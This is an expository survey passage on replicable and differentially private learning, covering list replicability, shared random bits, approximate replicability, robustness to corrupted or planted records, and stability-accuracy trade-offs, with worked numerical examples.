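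An online adversary can present the sequence in reverse order, so an efficient learner can do little better than guess each label. A PAC learner with n random examples can take the earliest string in its sample and compute everything after it. It then errs only on strings before that one, which make up about 1/n of new examples.

This classifier contains one of the records in full, so it is not private. Bun's learner instead privately chooses a position with a small fraction of the sample before it. It computes the string at that position from each of these earlier examples, and releases the string only if a private check confirms that enough of the results agree. This does not conflict with the conversion by Gonen and colleagues, because m₀ grows with the length of the strings for this class.

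Kalavasis and colleagues gave an efficient replicable algorithm for learning the same class. Two laboratories running it only have to agree on a position near the start of their samples. The string at that position depends on the target function and not on the sample, so both then return the same classifier.

A separation also holds in the other direction. Bun, Cohen and Desai (2024), in *Private PAC Learning May be Harder than Online Learning*, construct a class that has an efficient online learner making at most polynomially many mistakes, but no efficient private learner. Their assumptions are stronger, roughly those from which cryptographers can build *indistinguishability obfuscation*, a way to scramble programs so that nobody can tell apart the scrambled versions of two programs of the same size that compute the same function. Since voting would turn an efficient replicable learner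 into an efficient private one, this class has no efficient replicable learner either.

| Efficient algorithm to convert | Efficient algorithm wanted | Is a conversion always possible? |
|---|---|---|
| Replicable | Approximately private | Yes |
| Private, even purely private | Replicable | No, if re-randomisable public-key encryption exists |
| Statistical query | Replicable | Yes |
| Replicable | Statistical query | No |
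| Replicable or private | Online | No, if one-way functions exist |
| Online | Private or replicable | No, under assumptions close to those for obfuscation |

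## What is possible without shared random bits or exact agreement?

Every replicable algorithm so far needs both laboratories to use the same random bits, which is impossible if, for example, the first laboratory never recorded its seed. Rounding to a fixed grid does not solve the problem, because two runs still agree only about half the time when p is on a rounding boundary, such as 0.55 on a grid of tenths.

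### Why the best guarantee is one half

No other rule does better in the worst case. *List and Certificate Complexities in Replicable Learning* (Dixon, Pavan and colleagues, 2023) shows this with a chain of coins. Suppose an algorithm uses 1,000 flips and, for every coin, returns one canonical estimate with probability at least 2/3. If two coins' biases differ by 0.0001, the total variation distance between 1,000 flips of one and 1,000 flips of the other is at most 0.1, so the first coin's canonical estimate has probability at least 0.56 on the second coin too. Two different estimates can't both have a probability above one half, so the two coins have the same canonical estimate. After 10,000 such steps, the algorithm would have to give the same canonical estimate for a coin that never lands heads as for one that always does.

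With smaller steps, the argument rules out any guaranteed probability above 1/2. It also applies to any other task where the distribution can change gradually into one that shares no good output with the first. Global stability, the probability that a particular output recurs, is therefore at most 1/2 for all but trivial tasks.

Chase, Moran and Yehudayoff (2023) studied this limit for PAC learning in *Replicability and stability in learning*. A replicable algorithm whose runs agree 60% of the time can be improved until they agree 99% of the time. Chase and colleagues proved that no general method improves global stability in this way, and that for some classes even the best learner has a global stability below 1%. A deterministic algorithm has no random bits to share, so its two runs can't be guaranteed to agree more than half the time either, except in trivial cases.

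### A short list of answers

The rounded estimate for the coin with p = 0.55 is unpredictable, but it is almost always 0.5 or 0.6. Chase and colleagues and, independently, Dixon and colleagues turned this into a definition. An algorithm is *L-list replicable* if, for every β > 0, there is a sample size at which every distribution D has a list of at most L good outputs with

Pr[A(S) is on the list] ≥ 1 − β.

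The list may depend on the distribution D but not on the sample. For the coin, rounding gives a list of two outputs, and the chain argument rules out a list of one.

For every class, the best possible global stability is 1/L, where L is the smallest list size that works at every accuracy. A list of size L gives global stability close to 1/L because one of the L outputs must appear with probability at least (1 − β)/L. To see why no class can do better, consider a learner with global stability 0.31. We can run it on many separate samples and return any classifier that appears in at least 28% of the runs and does well on fresh data. With enough runs, the observed frequencies are within 0.03 of the true probabilities, so the returned classifier has a true probability above 1/4. At most three classifiers can have a probability that high, so a list of three is enough. The class can therefore also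 be learned with global stability as close to 1/3 as we like.

In the realizable setting, Chase and colleagues learn the class of all 2^d labelings of d points with a list of only d classifiers. Their learner picks a small random cut-off, which the laboratories don't need to share. It gives each point whose frequency exceeds the cut-off its observed label and labels all the other points 1. If we order the points from most to least common, the points above the cut-off are almost always the first j for some j, so there are only d likely outputs.

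For thresholds on any finite number of points, a list of two is enough. The learner goes through the thresholds in order and stops at the first whose training error is below a tolerance that rises slightly at each step. The true error falls as the tolerance rises, so they cross once, and the learner almost always stops at one of two neighbouring thresholds. With more points, the steps in the tolerance must be smaller and the learner needs more data, so the method does not extend to the whole real line.

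A class has a finite list size exactly when its Littlestone dimension is finite, but the two numbers can differ greatly. The Littlestone dimension of thresholds grows without bound as the number of points increases, yet a list of two outputs is always enough. *Local Borsuk-Ulam, Stability, and Replicability* (Chase, Chornomaz and colleagues, 2023) also gives classes whose list size is at least exponential in their Littlestone dimension.

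### Colouring the space of distributions

We can see why the lists can't be shorter still by colouring each distribution according to the algorithm's most frequent output on it. Very similar distributions produce nearly the same samples, so at most L colours can occur close to any one distribution. Each colour must be a good output for every distribution that has it, which limits how far its region can extend. If k of these regions have to meet somewhere, then L must be at least k.

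For one coin, the possible biases form a line segment, and two regions meet at each boundary. For two coins, they form a square. In a grid of square tiles, four meet at each interior corner, but if the rows are staggered like bricks in a wall, at most three meet at any point. Every division of the square into small regions has a point where at least three meet. Dixon and colleagues proved that the shortest possible list for estimating the biases of d coins to within ε each has d + 1 outputs. For ten coins, rounding each estimate separately can give 1,024 different answers, but using staggered cubes gives at most 11.

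Chen, Bastan and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of List Replicability*, determined how much data this takes. A list of d + 1 outputs needs about d²/ε² flips in total, up to logarithmic factors, compared with d/ε² for ordinary estimation. For 100 coins, the shortest list therefore takes about 100 times as many flips as ordinary estimation. The best earlier algorithm used about d³/ε² flips. With a list of k outputs, for k between d + 1 and 2^d, the number of flips falls to about d²/(ε² log k), so squaring the list's length halves the number of flips.

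The lower bound uses the same colouring. In a cube of bias vectors with sides of 4ε, no colour can appear on two opposite faces, because no estimate is within ε of both. A topological lemma then guarantees that some ball of radius r contains at least

(1 + r/(6ε))^d

colours. With too few flips, all the bias vectors in this ball produce such similar data that each of these outputs must be fairly likely at the centre. There are too many of them for a list of k.

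### Covering a sphere

The argument for classifiers uses a sphere. Take d points that a class can label in every way, and write the labels as 1 and −1. Choose numbers t₁, ..., t_d whose absolute values add up to 1, and let point i occur with probability |t_i| and have the sign of t_i as its label. These distributions form a surface that can be stretched into a sphere. (For d = 3, it is the surface of an octahedron.) A classifier h has error

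(1 − Σ_i h(i)t_i)/2,

which is below 1/2 exactly when the sum is positive. So the distributions on which h beats random guessing form an open hemisphere, and any list-replicable learner gives a cover of the sphere by sets that each lie in one.

Chase, Chornomaz and colleagues used only the fact that such a set never contains two opposite points. They proved that some point then lies in at least ⌈d/2⌉ + 1 of the sets, and that this number can't be improved without a further assumption. In *Tight list replicability bounds via a novel sphere covering theorem*, Blondal, Hatami and colleagues (2026) used the hemispheres themselves to show that d of the sets must overlap. Every learner that beats random guessing by a fixed margin therefore needs a list at least as long as the VC dimension. Previously, this was known only for errors below 1/d.

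Their proof uses the centre u_i of the hemisphere that contains the i-th set. At each point x of the sphere, take a weighted average of the u_i for the sets that contain x, with weights that vary continuously. This average makes an acute angle with x, so it is never zero, and we can rescale it to a point g(x) on the sphere. If no d sets overlapped, each average would combine at most d − 1 of the u_i, so all the averages would lie in finitely many subspaces of lower dimension, and g would miss some point of the sphere. A sphere with one point removed can be mapped continuously and one-to-one to a flat space of the same dimension. The Borsuk–Ulam theorem says that a continuous map from a sphere to such a space sends some pair of opposite points to the same place, so g(x) would equal g(−x) for some x. Then g(x) would make an acute angle with both x and −x, which is impossible, so some d sets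 must overlap.

The theorem also gives exact list sizes for half-spaces with a margin. The data are points on the unit sphere in d dimensions, a flat boundary through the centre separates the two labels, and no data lie within distance γ, the margin, of the boundary. *Borsuk-Ulam and Replicable Learning of Large-Margin Halfspaces* (2025) had put the list size between ⌈d/2⌉ + 1 and d. Blondal and colleagues proved that it is exactly d for every margin below 1/√2, and ⌈d/2⌉ + 1 for margins close enough to 1. If the learner must return a half-space, the list size is d for every margin.

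In 1,000 dimensions with a margin of 0.5, for example, the list has 1,000 classifiers, although the Littlestone dimension is at most 4. The Littlestone dimension limits the list size for ordinary classes, but half-spaces with a margin are a partial class because their labels are undefined near the boundary.

For other classes, the list can be much shorter than the number of dimensions needed to represent the class as half-spaces. Blondal, Hatami and colleagues (2026), in *Sign-Rank, Index, and List Replicability*, showed that a list of three classifiers is enough for the lines in a finite projective plane, however large the plane is. The number of dimensions needed to represent these lines as half-spaces grows polynomially with the size of the plane.

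Zhang (2026) proved in *Sharp Logarithmic-Product Bounds for List Replicability of Sign Matrices* that any class of m functions on n points has a list size of at most 805 · ln(2m) · ln(2n). For a trillion functions on a trillion points, this bound is about 650,000 outputs. Some classes need lists of this order, so a constant multiple of log m is not always enough. Chase and colleagues had left open whether it was.

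### How many random bits are enough?

A few shared random bits can overcome the limit of one half. Let η be the best global stability for a task. Hopkins and Moran (2025), in *The Role of Randomness in Stability*, proved that the number of shared bits needed for two runs to agree with probability above 1/2 lies between log₂(1/η) and log₂(1/η) + 1. For ρ-replicability, it is enough to have log₂(1/η) + log₂(1/ρ) bits, rounded up.

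For three coins, the shortest list has four outputs, so η is 1/4 and the laboratories need two or three shared random bits. Nine bits are enough for 99% agreement. A random grid, by contrast, uses a real number for each coin's offset.

Here is how three bits work:

1. Each laboratory runs a globally stable algorithm on many fresh samples and records how often each output appears.
2. The three shared bits select one of eight closely spaced cut-offs just below 1/4.
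3. Each laboratory returns the first output, in a fixed order, whose frequency is at least the cut-off.

At most four outputs can have probabilities this high, and at least one of them is safely above all the cut-offs. Each of the other three can be too close to at most one cut-off, so at least five of the eight cut-offs give both laboratories the same set of outputs to choose from. The laboratories therefore agree with probability about 5/8 or more. With nine bits there are 512 cut-offs, and at most three of them can give the laboratories different sets.

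For the lower bound, suppose two runs that share ℓ random bits agree with probability above 1/2. Then for every distribution, at least one string of ℓ bits has a canonical output that appears more than half the time. If we run the algorithm with that string on many samples and take the most common result, we almost always get the canonical output. A run that picks its own string at random picks a suitable one with probability at least 2^(−ℓ), so the algorithm has a global stability of nearly 2^(−ℓ) without any shared bits. If one shared bit were enough for three coins, there would be an algorithm for them with a global stability of nearly 1/2, which is impossible.

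Using fewer random bits can require more data, because the laboratories have to estimate the frequencies very precisely. Methods based on correlated sampling need fewer examples, but the number of random bits they use grows with the number of possible outputs. Hopkins and Moran left open whether a replicable learner can use few examples and few bits at once.

In agnostic learning, the number of bits must depend on the permitted excess error α. Chase, Chornomaz and colleagues showed that, for an infinite class, no single list size works for every α. But Hopkins and Moran found that the number of bits grows slowly as α shrinks. For a class with VC dimension v and Littlestone dimension d, a polynomial in d plus O(v log(1/α)) bits are enough for two runs to agree more than half the time. Halving α therefore adds at most about v bits, up to a constant factor.

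The agnostic learner runs a realizable learner on every labelling that the class allows, as in the earlier conversion from realizable to agnostic learning, but it picks one of the accurate results at random. The class allows at most n^(O(v)) labellings of n points, so the chance of picking the classifier that keeps recurring is not too small. The logarithm of this chance gives the term with v.

The link to differential privacy is looser. Given an algorithm with global stability η, Hopkins and Moran construct an (ε, δ)-private one that uses about

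log₂(1/η) + log₂(1/ε) + log₂(1/δ)

random bits, plus smaller terms, and more data. With η = 1/4, ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶, the three terms add up to about 22. By comparison, the differentially private release of the 2020 US census used an estimated 90 terabytes of random bits.

In the other direction, a private algorithm that uses k random bits has global stability of order 2^(−k), but only if ε is below 1/√(n log n) and δ is below 1/n, up to constants. Under these conditions the algorithm is also perfectly generalizing, so the outputs it can produce on a typical sample must together be common on fresh samples too. There are at most 2^k of these outputs, so at least one recurs with probability of order 2^(−k). Many private algorithms have a larger ε. Subsampling can lower it, but choosing the subsample takes many more random bits.

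### Three weaker kinds of agreement

Even with unlimited shared bits, no replicable learner exists for thresholds on the real line, and agnostic learning of a class with VC dimension v takes at least about v² examples. In *Approximate Replicability in Learning*, Max Hopkins, Russell Impagliazzo and Christopher Ye therefore relax the requirement that two runs return identical classifiers. They define three alternatives:

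- *Pointwise replicability.* For every distribution and every fixed point x, the two classifiers give x different labels with probability below ρ.
- *Approximate replicability.* With probability above 1 − ρ, the two classifiers differ on at most a fraction γ of new points.
- *Semi-replicability.* The two classifiers are identical with probability at least 1 − ρ, but the runs share a set of unlabelled examples as well as random bits.

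If two clinics train separate classifiers, pointwise replicability means that any given patient would very probably get the same diagnosis from both. Each run may still produce classifiers that disagree on some patient. Pointwise replicability also implies a form of approximate replicability. If the classifiers disagree on any given point with probability at most 0.0001, the expected fraction of points on which they disagree is also at most 0.0001. By Markov's inequality, the probability that they disagree on more than 1% of points is therefore at most 1%.

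Ignoring logarithmic factors, agnostic learning to within α of the best error takes the following numbers of examples:

| Kind of agreement | Enough for every class | Needed for every class |
|---|---|---|
| Pointwise | v/(ρ²α²) + 1/(ρ²α⁴) | v/(ρ²α²) |
| Approximate, with γ = ρ | v/(ρ²α²), plus terms without v | v/(ρ²α²) |
| Semi-replicable | v²/(ρ²α²) labelled and v/α shared | v²/(ρ²α²) labelled |

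The pointwise learner runs an ordinary learner on about 1/ρ² separate samples and has the resulting classifiers vote on each point. The two laboratories share a random cut-off for every point x, and each answers 1 if the fraction of votes for 1 is at least the cut-off. With 10,000 classifiers that are evenly split on a point, the two laboratories' fractions differ by about 0.006 on average, so the cut-off falls between them, and the laboratories disagree, about 0.6% of the time.

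On its own, this vote can be inaccurate. Suppose there are only two points, equally likely and both with label 1, and the class has two functions, each of which gives the label 0 to a different one of the points. Each function has an error of 1/2, so an ordinary learner may return either one at random. The votes on both points are then evenly split, and with probability 1/4 the cut-offs make both answers wrong. (An anonymous reviewer found this example, which exposed an error in an earlier version of the paper.)

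Hopkins, Impagliazzo and Ye therefore estimate the labels of common points separately and directly, using random cut-offs. This adds the term with α⁴. Each remaining point has a small probability, so the errors from random cut-offs there average out.

The approximate learner works in much the same way. But if a single point has probability above γ, disagreeing on that point alone is more disagreement than is allowed, so both runs must find every such point and give it the same label.

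In the realizable setting, approximate agreement takes fewer examples. Two classifiers with error at most α differ on at most a fraction 2α of points, so accuracy alone almost guarantees approximate agreement. But the definition also covers distributions that no function in the class fits, so the learner first uses a random cut-off to decide whether the class fits the data well enough, and returns a fixed classifier if it doesn't. For constant ρ and γ, about v/α examples are enough, as in ordinary learning.

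In semi-replicable learning, both runs use the shared points to reduce the class to the same finite list, with one function for each way the class can label those points. With about v/α shared points, the logarithm of the list's length is about v, up to logarithmic factors. The replicable learner for finite classes then needs about v²/(ρ²α²) labelled examples. So sharing unlabelled data makes replicable learning possible for every class with finite VC dimension, but the number of labelled examples needed still grows with v².

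### Thresholds on the real line

All three relaxations make thresholds learnable. For pointwise agreement, the vote becomes simple because one shared cut-off is enough for the whole line. If the cut-off is 0.37, a laboratory that has learned 10,000 thresholds from separate samples returns the 3,700th lowest. This is one of the learned thresholds, so it is accurate if they all are, and the common points need no special treatment. If one laboratory returned 18.31 degrees and the other 18.34, they would disagree about a substance that melts at 18.32 degrees, but they would agree about it for most other values of the cut-off.

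Hopkins, Impagliazzo and Ye use quantiles to reach approximate agreement. With α = 0.1, each laboratory sorts its temperatures and marks about 30 places that divide them into equal groups. The laboratories then use the exponential mechanism and correlated sampling to choose the same mark, say the 12th. Their 12th marks differ, but few temperatures fall between them. The marks lie close together wherever the data do, so the method also works for distributions on which no fixed grid would help. It needs about 1/γ² + 1/(ρ²α²) examples, up to logarithmic factors.

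With shared unlabelled data, the laboratories can agree exactly. A shared set of 100 temperatures divides the line into 101 parts, so both laboratories choose from the same 101 thresholds. The shared temperatures act as a grid that fits the distribution.

### Why all three still need a shared random bit

Suppose every example has the same temperature and a coin flip decides its label. Labelling that temperature is then a coin problem, so without shared random bits, two runs disagree half the time for some bias of the coin. This violates pointwise replicability at that temperature and, because every example has that temperature, approximate replicability for any γ below 1. Shared unlabelled examples don't help, because they are all identical and contain no randomness to replace the random bits.

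Hopkins, Impagliazzo and Ye prove that approximate agreement can fail even when the data are spread over two equally likely points and the runs only have to agree on one of them. Each point's label comes from its own coin, so the possible distributions form a square, with one coin's bias along each axis. The learner can output four pairs of labels, and each pair has a region of the square where it appears with probability at least 0.1. These regions cover the square, and if the learner is accurate, none of them touches two opposite sides. As with the tiles, three of them must meet at some point in the square. Any three of the four pairs include two that differ on both labels, either 00 and 11 or 01 and 10. Where those regions meet, two runs without shared bits disagree on both labels with probability at least 2%.

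## What do these guarantees say about altered data?

Uniform stability and differential privacy compare datasets that differ in one record. Replicability compares samples from the same distribution. Real data often change in other ways. A faulty instrument may spoil a hundred records, the second laboratory's coin may have a slightly different bias from the first's, or someone may plant false records to influence the result.

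### Several changed records

Under pure privacy, changing k records can multiply the probability of an outcome by at most e^(kε), as in the walk from 1,000 tails to 1,000 heads. This property is called *group privacy*. Under approximate privacy, δ also grows with k. The bound for uniform stability grows only linearly, because k changes of at most γ add up to at most kγ.

For ε = 0.1, δ = 10⁻⁶ and γ = 0.001, the limits are:

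| Records changed | Factor on any probability | Added term from δ | Change in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 0.000001 | 0.001 |
| 10 | 2.7 | 0.000016 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 22,000 | 0.21 | 0.1 |

After a hundred changes, an outcome that had a chance of one in 22,000 could be certain, so the privacy guarantee is almost worthless. The Laplace mechanism actually reaches this limit. With ε = 0.1, it adds noise of scale 10 to the number of heads. If we turn 100 tails into heads, the chance that the published count is at or above the new true count rises from ½ · e^(−10) to ½, which is a factor of 22,000. (If all hundred records come from one person, user-level privacy is the appropriate guarantee.)

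Group privacy is more useful for very rare outcomes. Under pure privacy, an outcome with probability 10⁻⁹ still has probability at most 0.00002 after a hundred changes to the data.

### A shifted source

Now suppose two laboratories run a ρ-replicable algorithm on m examples each, but their data come from different distributions D₁ and D₂. Let δ be the total variation distance between D₁ and D₂ (here it is not the privacy parameter). Somebody who knows both distributions can draw one record from each so that the two records differ with probability only δ. This is a *coupling*, and it lets us bound how often the laboratories disagree:

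1. Let S₁ be the first laboratory's sample from D₁ and S₂ the second's from D₂.
2. Pair every record of S₂ with a record from D₁ in this way. The new records form a sample T from D₁, which is identical to S₂ except with probability at most mδ.
3. S₁ and T are independent samples from D₁, so the algorithm returns the same output on both with probability at least 1 − ρ.

The laboratories therefore disagree with probability at most ρ + mδ. With m = 1,000, δ = 0.0001 and ρ = 0.01, this bound is 0.11.

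Bun and colleagues prove a similar bound by requiring both samples to come entirely from the part that D₁ and D₂ have in common. The probability of agreement is then at least (1 − δ)^(2m) · (1 − ρ), which allows the laboratories in this example to disagree up to 19% of the time. (The printed lemma has ρ where it needs 1 − ρ.)

Both bounds can be far too pessimistic. For coins, δ is the difference between the two biases, so a δ of 0.0001 could mean biases of 0.5 and 0.5001. With 1,000 flips, mδ is 0.1. Coupling whole samples instead of single records replaces mδ with the total variation distance between 1,000 flips of one coin and 1,000 flips of the other, which is only about 0.0025. The random-grid estimator needed 187,000 flips, which puts mδ above 1 and makes the bound useless. Yet the change in bias shifts the average by only 0.0001. With cells of width 0.08, this raises the chance that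 a boundary separates the two laboratories' averages by at most about 0.1 percentage points.

If the shift is large enough to change which outputs are good, an accurate algorithm has to change its output. For example, two laboratories whose coins have biases 0.5 and 0.7 should get different answers.

The output distribution of a purely private algorithm also changes little when the data source shifts slightly. Drawing one record from D₂ instead of D₁ multiplies the probability of any outcome, averaged over samples, by at most 1 + δ(e^ε − 1). With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.0001, switching all 1,000 records in a sample multiplies it by at most about 1.01.

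### One planted record

Replicability alone gives no protection against a single malicious record. Suppose every record contains a 64-bit number. Take any replicable algorithm and modify it to use 64 extra shared random bits as a password. The modified algorithm returns 7 if any record contains the password and otherwise runs as before.

The password is independent of the data, so the probability that any of 1,000 random records contains it is below 10⁻¹⁶, whatever their distribution. The modified algorithm is therefore practically as accurate and as replicable as the original. But the laboratories publish their random seed, so anyone can read the password, put it in one record, and make the algorithm return 7 regardless of the other 999 records.

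Keeping the seed secret would stop this attack, but then the second laboratory could not use it. A private algorithm does limit the effect of one planted record if the attacker doesn't know the algorithm's random bits.

A planted record can change only one block's vote, so the voting reduction protects a replicable algorithm even if its seed is public, provided the noise in the vote count stays secret. If 90 of 100 blocks would have returned the same answer, 20 planted records leave that answer with at least 70 votes and every other answer with at most 30.

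### From privacy to robustness

An estimator is *robust* if it stays accurate when an adversary corrupts a fraction of its data. In the strictest version, the adversary sees the whole sample before choosing which records to replace and with what. John Tukey and Peter Huber began the systematic study of robustness in the 1960s, and Cynthia Dwork and Jing Lei connected it to differential privacy in 2009.

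One direction of the connection follows from group privacy. Suppose a purely ε-private algorithm gives a bad answer with probability β on clean data. After an adversary changes k records, that probability is at most e^(kε) · β. With ε = 0.1 and β = 10⁻⁶, it is at most about 2.2% after 100 changes. In general, the algorithm tolerates about ln(1/β)/ε changes.

The number of tolerated changes is usually a tiny fraction of the data. To tolerate 1% corrupted records in a dataset of 100,000 with ε = 0.1, and fail at most 1% of the time, the argument requires β to be below about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁶. Georgiev and Hopkins (2022) point out in *Privacy Induces Robustness* that repeating a private algorithm to make failure rarer does not help, because each repetition leaks more information. Repeating it t times can multiply ln(1/β) by about t, but it also multiplies ε by t, so the number of tolerated changes stays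 about the same. With approximate privacy, δ must also be exponentially small.

Some private algorithms have such small failure probabilities. The Laplace noise in a private average of n flips exceeds α in magnitude with probability e^(−αεn), so the noise alone would allow about a fraction α of the flips to be corrupted. This is consistent with the fact that corrupting a fraction α of the flips moves the average by at most α. Georgiev and Hopkins show that the best private algorithms for many statistical problems are also robust because their failure probabilities are so small, though some take exponential time.

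Georgiev and Hopkins also used this connection to prove a limit on efficient purely private learners of parity functions. If such a learner needed only order log(1/β)/(εα) examples for every β, it would tolerate wrong labels on a fraction of order α of them. It could then find a nearly optimal solution to a system of equations modulo 2 that has no perfect solution, and finding one is NP-hard.

### From robustness to privacy

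A robust algorithm isn't necessarily private. The median of 1,001 salaries barely moves when somebody corrupts a few of them, but publishing it reveals one employee's exact salary. *Private Robust Estimation by Stabilizing Convex Relaxations* (2021) identifies two differences between privacy and robustness. Privacy has to hold for every dataset, while robustness only makes sense for data from a reasonable distribution. Privacy also has to hide ordinary records, not just outliers.

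Dwork and Lei's *propose-test-release* is a general method for making robust estimators private. It proposes a limit on how much the estimate can change near the actual dataset, privately tests whether the dataset is far from any that would break this limit, and releases a noisy estimate only if the test succeeds. According to *From Robustness to Privacy and Back* (Asi, Ullman and Zakynthinou, 2023), the error can be about 1/ε times as large as necessary.

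Asi and colleagues found a better conversion, as did Hopkins, Kamath and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness Implies Privacy in Statistical Estimation*, working independently. Both use the exponential mechanism with an unusual score. For a robust algorithm f, the score of a possible answer t is based on

len(S; t) = the smallest number of records in S that one must change to make f return t.

The mechanism then picks t with probability proportional to exp(−ε · len(S; t)/2).

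Suppose f is the median of 1,001 different salaries, which is the 501st in order. Making the 511th salary the median requires replacing ten salaries below it with salaries above it, so the 511th salary has a score of 10. With ε = 1, its weight is e^(−5) times the median's, or about 0.7% of it. A salary 30 places from the median has about 3 × 10⁻⁷ times the median's weight.

Changing one record of S changes each score by at most 1, because one more change restores the original record. The mechanism therefore satisfies pure ε-differential privacy, even if f is inaccurate or the data are not a random sample.

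Accuracy does depend on robustness. If an answer t has a score of at most K, then f would return t on a dataset with K corrupted records, so t must be close to the truth if f tolerates that much corruption. Answers with higher scores can be bad. Each has a small weight, but there may be a great many of them. If the answers are vectors of d numbers with length at most R, and we don't distinguish answers closer than α₀, the mechanism returns an answer with a score above

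K = (2/ε) · (d ln(R/α₀ + 1) + ln(1/β))

with probability at most β. For a single salary figure with R = $1,000,000, α₀ = $100, β = 1% and ε = 1, K is about 28. With 10,000 records, f therefore has to tolerate corruption of 0.28% of them. For a vector of 100 numbers with the same R and α₀, K is about 1,850, or 18.5% of the records.

Asi and colleagues show that if f has error at most α under this much corruption, the private algorithm has error at most 4α and failure probability at most 2β. The algorithm f must be deterministic, but we can make a randomised one deterministic if we accept twice the error and failure probability.

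The range of answers has to be bounded because no purely private algorithm can cover an infinite range. Approximate privacy avoids this restriction. In the version by Hopkins and colleagues, the mechanism chooses only among answers with low scores, and it usually returns no answer if there are none. This version requires f to meet a stronger robustness condition on every dataset. Whenever f returns an answer, changing a small fraction of the records must either leave that answer nearly the same or make f return no answer. The number of examples needed then includes a term of order log(1/δ)/ε instead of one that grows with log R.

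In general, the mechanism is not efficient, because finding a score may require searching through all possible datasets. Hopkins and colleagues made it efficient for some important problems by using robust estimators based on *sums of squares*, a method that replaces the search with a convex optimisation problem. For example, they can estimate the mean of a d-dimensional Gaussian to within Euclidean distance α in polynomial time, with pure privacy and about

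d/α² + d/(αε) + d log R/ε

examples, ignoring logarithmic factors. This is nearly the best possible number even without a limit on computing time.

For estimating a single number, the two conversions make privacy and robustness almost the same problem. Asi and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the smallest possible error with pure privacy equals, up to a constant factor, the smallest possible error when an adversary can corrupt on the order of log n/ε records. The failure probabilities in the two settings may differ by a power of n. In d dimensions, the argument leaves a gap of about a factor of d.

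### Stability without privacy

Robustness and privacy are both hard to guarantee. If the only aim is to make a numerical output less sensitive to the data, averaging can do this more easily. *Bagging*, for example, runs an algorithm on many random subsets of the data and averages the results.

Subsampling already gave some stability. For a learner that runs on a random 29 of 2,900 temperatures, γ was at most 0.01. The argument for that bound compares the distributions of subsets, as a privacy proof would. Barber and Samworth (2026), in *Algorithmic stability via ensembling*, show that it greatly overestimates the effect of a typical record. For any algorithm with outputs between 0 and 1, let A_bag(S) be its average output over subsets that each contain a fraction p of the n records. Then, for every dataset S,

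(1/n) · Σ_i (A_bag(S) − A_bag(S without record i))² ≤ p/(4(n − 1)(1 − p)).

In the temperature example, removing a random record changes the expected loss by at most about 0.0009 in root mean square, less than a tenth of the bound from comparing distributions. For a fixed p, the new bound shrinks as n grows, while the other stays at p.

This is because many records cannot all have a large influence on one bounded number. A record's influence is how much higher or lower the output tends to be when the subset includes it. An output between 0 and 1 has a variance of at most 1/4, so the records' individual contributions to that variance can total at most 1/4.

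A few records can still affect the output much more than the rest. If the algorithm returns 1 when its subset includes a certain record and 0 otherwise, removing that record changes the average by p, while removing any other record changes it very little. Bagging therefore does not protect against a record that an attacker has chosen to be influential. It also does not make the output private, because the exact average over all subsets is a deterministic function of the data.

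Barber and Samworth prove a similar result for corrupted records, where the algorithm averages its outputs over many noisy copies of the data. Again, the bound improves with n, while the one obtained through privacy does not. But their result assumes that the corrupted records are in random positions. Averaging may also move the output away from what the original algorithm would have returned, and they leave open how much this reduces accuracy.

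### What stability costs in accuracy

An algorithm that ignores its data is perfectly stable, so requiring more stability must at some point reduce accuracy. Chakraborty, Luo and Barber (2026), in *Stability and Accuracy Trade-offs in Statistical Estimation*, find that point for several problems. Their *worst-case stability* limits how far the estimate itself may move when one record changes.

When we estimate a coin's probability of heads, halving the most that one flip can change the estimate can force a large error. The average of 1,000 flips moves by at most 0.001 when one flip changes, so requiring that much stability doesn't reduce accuracy. Suppose we instead require the estimate to move by at most 0.0005. Changing 1,000 tails to heads one at a time then moves it by at most 0.5 in total, but the true probability is 0 for a coin that always lands tails and 1 for a coin that always lands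 heads. The estimate must therefore be off by at least 0.25 for one of these coins. The same is true for any number of flips n if the limit is 1/(2n).

This also quantifies the rule that a useful ε must be at least of order 1/n. Averaging a private algorithm's output over its own random choices gives a stable estimate whose mean squared error is no larger. For 1,000 flips and ε = 0.001, any purely private estimate of the bias therefore has a root mean square error of at least about 0.25 for some coin.

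When records can be arbitrarily large, accuracy falls gradually as the stability requirement becomes stricter. A single enormous salary can move an average by any amount, so the estimator has to discard or limit extreme values, which introduces error. If the root mean square of the records is at most r, the estimator can match the accuracy of the ordinary average only if one record can move the estimate by about r/√n. *Average-case stability*, which limits the effect of a randomly chosen record for every dataset, is much less restrictive here, because a limit of 24r/n still allows the usual accuracy up to a constant factor.

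### Privacy noise and corrupted participants

Privacy and robustness can also interfere with each other. In *federated learning*, participants keep their own data and send a server only gradients, which indicate how to adjust a shared model. Honest participants may add Gaussian noise to their gradients to protect their records. Because some participants may be malicious, the server combines the gradients with a robust rule instead of a plain average.

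Boudou and colleagues analyse one such algorithm, in which the server averages the set of gradients that are least spread out. They find that more privacy noise first worsens the generalisation gap and then improves it. With little noise, the malicious participants can mount an attack in two phases:

1. They watch the honest gradients for several rounds and try to work out whether a particular record is in the training data.
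2. They send a gradient that depends on the answer, but that is close enough to the honest ones for the server to accept it.

This makes the final model depend strongly on one record. Noise spreads out the honest gradients, which gives the attackers more room in the second phase. As long as the first phase still works, instability grows in proportion to the noise. But once there is enough noise to hide the record, the attackers can no longer adapt to it. The general bound on uniform stability from privacy then limits instability, which falls in proportion to 1/noise.

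In experiments with seven participants, one of them malicious, the gap rose and then fell, as the theory predicts, when logistic regression was trained on synthetic data and on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. A neural network trained on the CIFAR-10 images, which the theory does not cover, showed a broadly similar pattern. A model can have a small gap and still be inaccurate, because a model that has learned almost nothing performs equally badly on old and new data. Boudou and colleagues say that practical privacy settings usually fall in the range where more noise widens the gap.

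### Changing the input of a finished classifier

All the changes so far were to the training data. An attacker may instead slightly alter a new input, for example by changing a few pixels of a picture so that a classifier mislabels it. Uniform stability, differential privacy and replicability do not protect against this. An algorithm that returns the same classifier whatever its training data satisfies all three perfectly. Yet that classifier might give a temperature the label 1 if its third decimal digit is even and 0 if it is odd, so a change of 0.001 could change the label.

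In 2019 Mathias Lécuyer and colleagues applied the definition of differential privacy to a classifier's input instead. The "dataset" is a single input, such as a picture, and its neighbours are all the inputs within a chosen distance. The classifier labels many noisy copies of the input and returns the most common label.

If the noise is purely ε-private in this sense, moving the input within the chosen distance can lower the leading label's probability by at most a factor of e^ε and raise any other label's probability by at most the same factor. The leading label therefore remains the most probable if its original probability is more than e^(2ε) times that of the runner-up.

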